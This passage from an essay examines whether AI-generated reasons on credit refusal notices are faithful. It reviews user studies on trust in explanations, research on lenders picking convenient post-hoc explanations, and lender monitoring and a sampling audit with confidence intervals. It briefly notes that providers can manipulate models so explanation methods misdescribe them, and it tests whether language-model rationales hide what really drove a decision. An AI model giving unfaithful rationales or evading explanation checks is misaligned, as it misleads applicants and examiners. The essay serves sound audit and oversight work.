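| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Reasoning and one-sided arguments both raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones, so Palod and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that they persuade people without informing them. But neither helped people reject a wrong answer, which is a reviewer's job. Only presenting arguments both for and against the answer seemed to help with that, and the difference from the one-sided argument is about 11 judgements out of 96, which could be chance.

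People don't accept every explanation. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, participants guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer of them followed the AI when it gave a plausible but unfaithful explanation than when it gave none, and they tended to trust their own intuition. But few credit applicants have intuitions about how a model weighs a card balance. In a later online study, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), the same researchers were surprised to find that many participants spent little time on the explanations.

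Complaints are a poor guide to which explanations are unfaithful, because people may object to a reason that sounds odd rather than one that is false. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that participants underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. An applicant who reacted the same way would question a true reason that sounded odd, such as "age of automobile", and accept a false one that sounded familiar.

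### Examiners and conflicting interests

A regulator or consumer group has more expertise than an applicant but depends on what the lender discloses. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is a serious weakness wherever the two sides want different things. A developer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation, while a bank that has refused a loan wants one that the applicant can't use against it. Since the applicant may never deal with the bank again, a poor explanation is also unlikely to do much harm to the bank's reputation.

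Bordt and colleagues argue that a bank can choose from so many defensible explanations that it doesn't have to lie. They used four common methods to explain one prediction about a person's income. SHAP gave a large weight to the first of 12 inputs, while another method gave its largest weight to the ninth. On a set of German loan records, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

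The bank can also influence the explanation through its choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. The explanation also depends on the comparison group. In an artificial example with two groups of people, Bordt and colleagues compared a person first with their own group and then with everybody, and nearly all of the attribution moved from one input to the other. Researchers have also shown that a provider can manipulate a model so that standard explanation methods misdescribe it.

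Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so an examiner can't say which of two reasonable explanations is correct. A notice that gives an applicant's postcode as a reason is still false under any method if the model never used the postcode. But the argument is hard to rebut when the bank chooses among inputs that did affect the score, because it can defend each choice on technical grounds. For example, FinRegLab notes that lenders comparing applicants with the maximum possible score needn't adjust the comparison whenever the cut-off changes. That is a sensible reason, but a lender could also give it if it really chose the method to keep awkward factors off its notices.

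The best reply is that an examiner can limit which explanations a lender may choose without knowing the one true reason. Shanklin and colleagues accept that ambiguity lets providers select explanations that are hard to contest, but argue that a specific setting gives reasons to prefer some methods. For a credit notice, these include the form of the notice, the rules on its content and the purposes of the law. A lender that could choose among three attribution methods, four comparison groups and two ways of grouping inputs would have up to 24 possible notices for each applicant. A rule that fixed the method and the comparison group would leave at most two.

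When a lender chooses its explanation method matters as much as how many options it has. A lender that must record its choices before scoring anyone, and apply them to every applicant, can't pick the most convenient explanation for a particular person who might sue. It could still pick the method that produces the fewest awkward reasons on average. It could also choose among equally accurate models, which a rule about explanations wouldn't prevent. Current US rules are much looser, since they allow two comparisons and any method with similar results. Shanklin and colleagues found that the setting left some of the choices in the Wells Fargo method unresolved.

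Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner should ignore the explanations and test the model. An examiner needs to run the model on cases of their choosing even to check that an explanation matches it. With that access, they can look for discrimination directly, using their own data and measures. This is good advice for an examiner who wants to know whether a lender treats women or older people unfairly, but it doesn't help an individual applicant, who can't run the model and still needs to know which record to check.

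### What the lender can monitor

The lender has the model, the data and every notice it has sent, so it is in the best position to find errors. It can monitor the overall mix of reasons and compare the reasons that similar applicants get for similar denials, as FinRegLab describes, without computing new attributions.

A shift in the mix of reasons can have innocent causes. Suppose recent inquiries were the leading reason on 10% of notices in January and 20% in June. The lender may have run an advertising campaign that attracted people applying to several lenders at once, or an update may have changed the model or the explanation software. The lender can tell these causes apart by running January's applications through June's system. If inquiries are the leading reason on 10% of the resulting notices, the applicants have changed, whereas 20% would mean that the system has changed.

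This check misses any error present from the start. A program that has always printed "recent inquiries" when the real reason was overdrafts will produce a steady mix of reasons. Errors can also cancel out. If 5% of applicants get notices that wrongly cite late payments instead of credit use, and another 5% get the reverse, the totals stay the same even though one notice in ten is wrong.

Comparing the explanations given to similar applicants can expose some of those errors, particularly random ones from sampling. But accurate explanations can also differ between two people with nearly identical records. The two may fall on either side of a threshold in a decision tree, or two reasons may be so close in size that a small difference changes which ranks first. Comparison can also miss errors, because an amortised explainer can make the same mistake for a whole group of similar people.

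FinRegLab also mentions reviewing customer complaints, which can reveal wrong data and confusing wording. But people seem to notice wrong explanations so rarely that a lender shouldn't take a lack of complaints as evidence that its reasons are faithful.

### A sampling audit

The lender can check more directly by recalculating the reasons for a random sample of past notices with a slower, more exact method and counting the differences. For each notice, it needs the application data, model version and reference profile that it used at the time. With ten possible reasons, exact Shapley values for 300 notices take 307,200 model runs (1,024 per notice), or about five minutes if each run takes a thousandth of a second.

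Suppose that the slow method names a different leading reason for 12 of the 300. The disagreement rate in the sample is 4%, but another sample of 300 would give a somewhat different figure. A standard formula for the range of plausible rates, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *p̂* is the rate in the sample (0.04), *n* is the number of notices (300) and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is about 2.3% to 6.9%. For a lender that refuses 100,000 people a year, this means somewhere between 2,300 and 6,900 notices with a different leading reason. A sample of 1,200 with the same 4% rate would narrow the interval to between 3.0% and 5.3%. Even if the lender found no disagreements in 300 notices, the true rate could be as high as 1.3%.

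The leading reason is only one thing to count. If the two largest reasons are nearly equal, the fast method may put them in the wrong order but still print both, which does the applicant little harm. It is worse if the slow method's leading reason doesn't appear on the notice at all. The same audit might produce these invented results:

| Difference from the slow method | Notices out of 300 | Rate | 95% interval |
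|---|---|---|---|
| Different leading reason | 12 | 4% | 2.3% to 6.9% |
| Slow method's leading reason missing from the notice | 3 | 1% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| At least one of the four reasons differs | 30 | 10% | 7.1% to 13.9% |

The lender should also look at who received the 12 notices, because the overall rate of 4% could hide a much higher rate in one group. If 60 of the 300 applicants had very short credit files and nine of the 12 disagreements were among them, the rate for that group would be 15%, compared with about 1% for everyone else. With only 60 people, the interval would run from about 8% to 26%, so the lender would need a larger sample of such applicants to judge how bad the problem was.

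All these figures measure agreement with the slow method, which may itself be unfaithful. If both methods use the same unsuitable reference profile, or the same table that assigns an input to the wrong phrase, they will give the same wrong reason. If the slow method names the wrong leading reason on 10% of notices, a fast method that disagrees with it on 4% could be wrong on anywhere from 6% of notices to 14%. The error rate would be 6% if the fast method were right every time they differed and 14% if the slow method were, and the audit can't show where in that range it falls.

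To check the slow method, the lender has to test it against the model, for example by replacing the inputs under each reason and measuring how far the risk falls. The lender also has to decide what the notice claims, since tests of faithfulness can disagree. This check is still worth doing on a small sample before a large audit. If the slow method is wrong, comparing thousands of notices with it will only measure more precisely how well the lender has copied its mistakes.

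A bank that uses a language model's rationales has no slow version to recompute. The nearest equivalent is a hint test on a random sample of past refusals. The bank reruns each case several times without the loan officer's note, finds the refusals that usually become approvals, and counts how many of their original rationales mentioned the note. The same interval formula applies, but the result covers only the note's influence.
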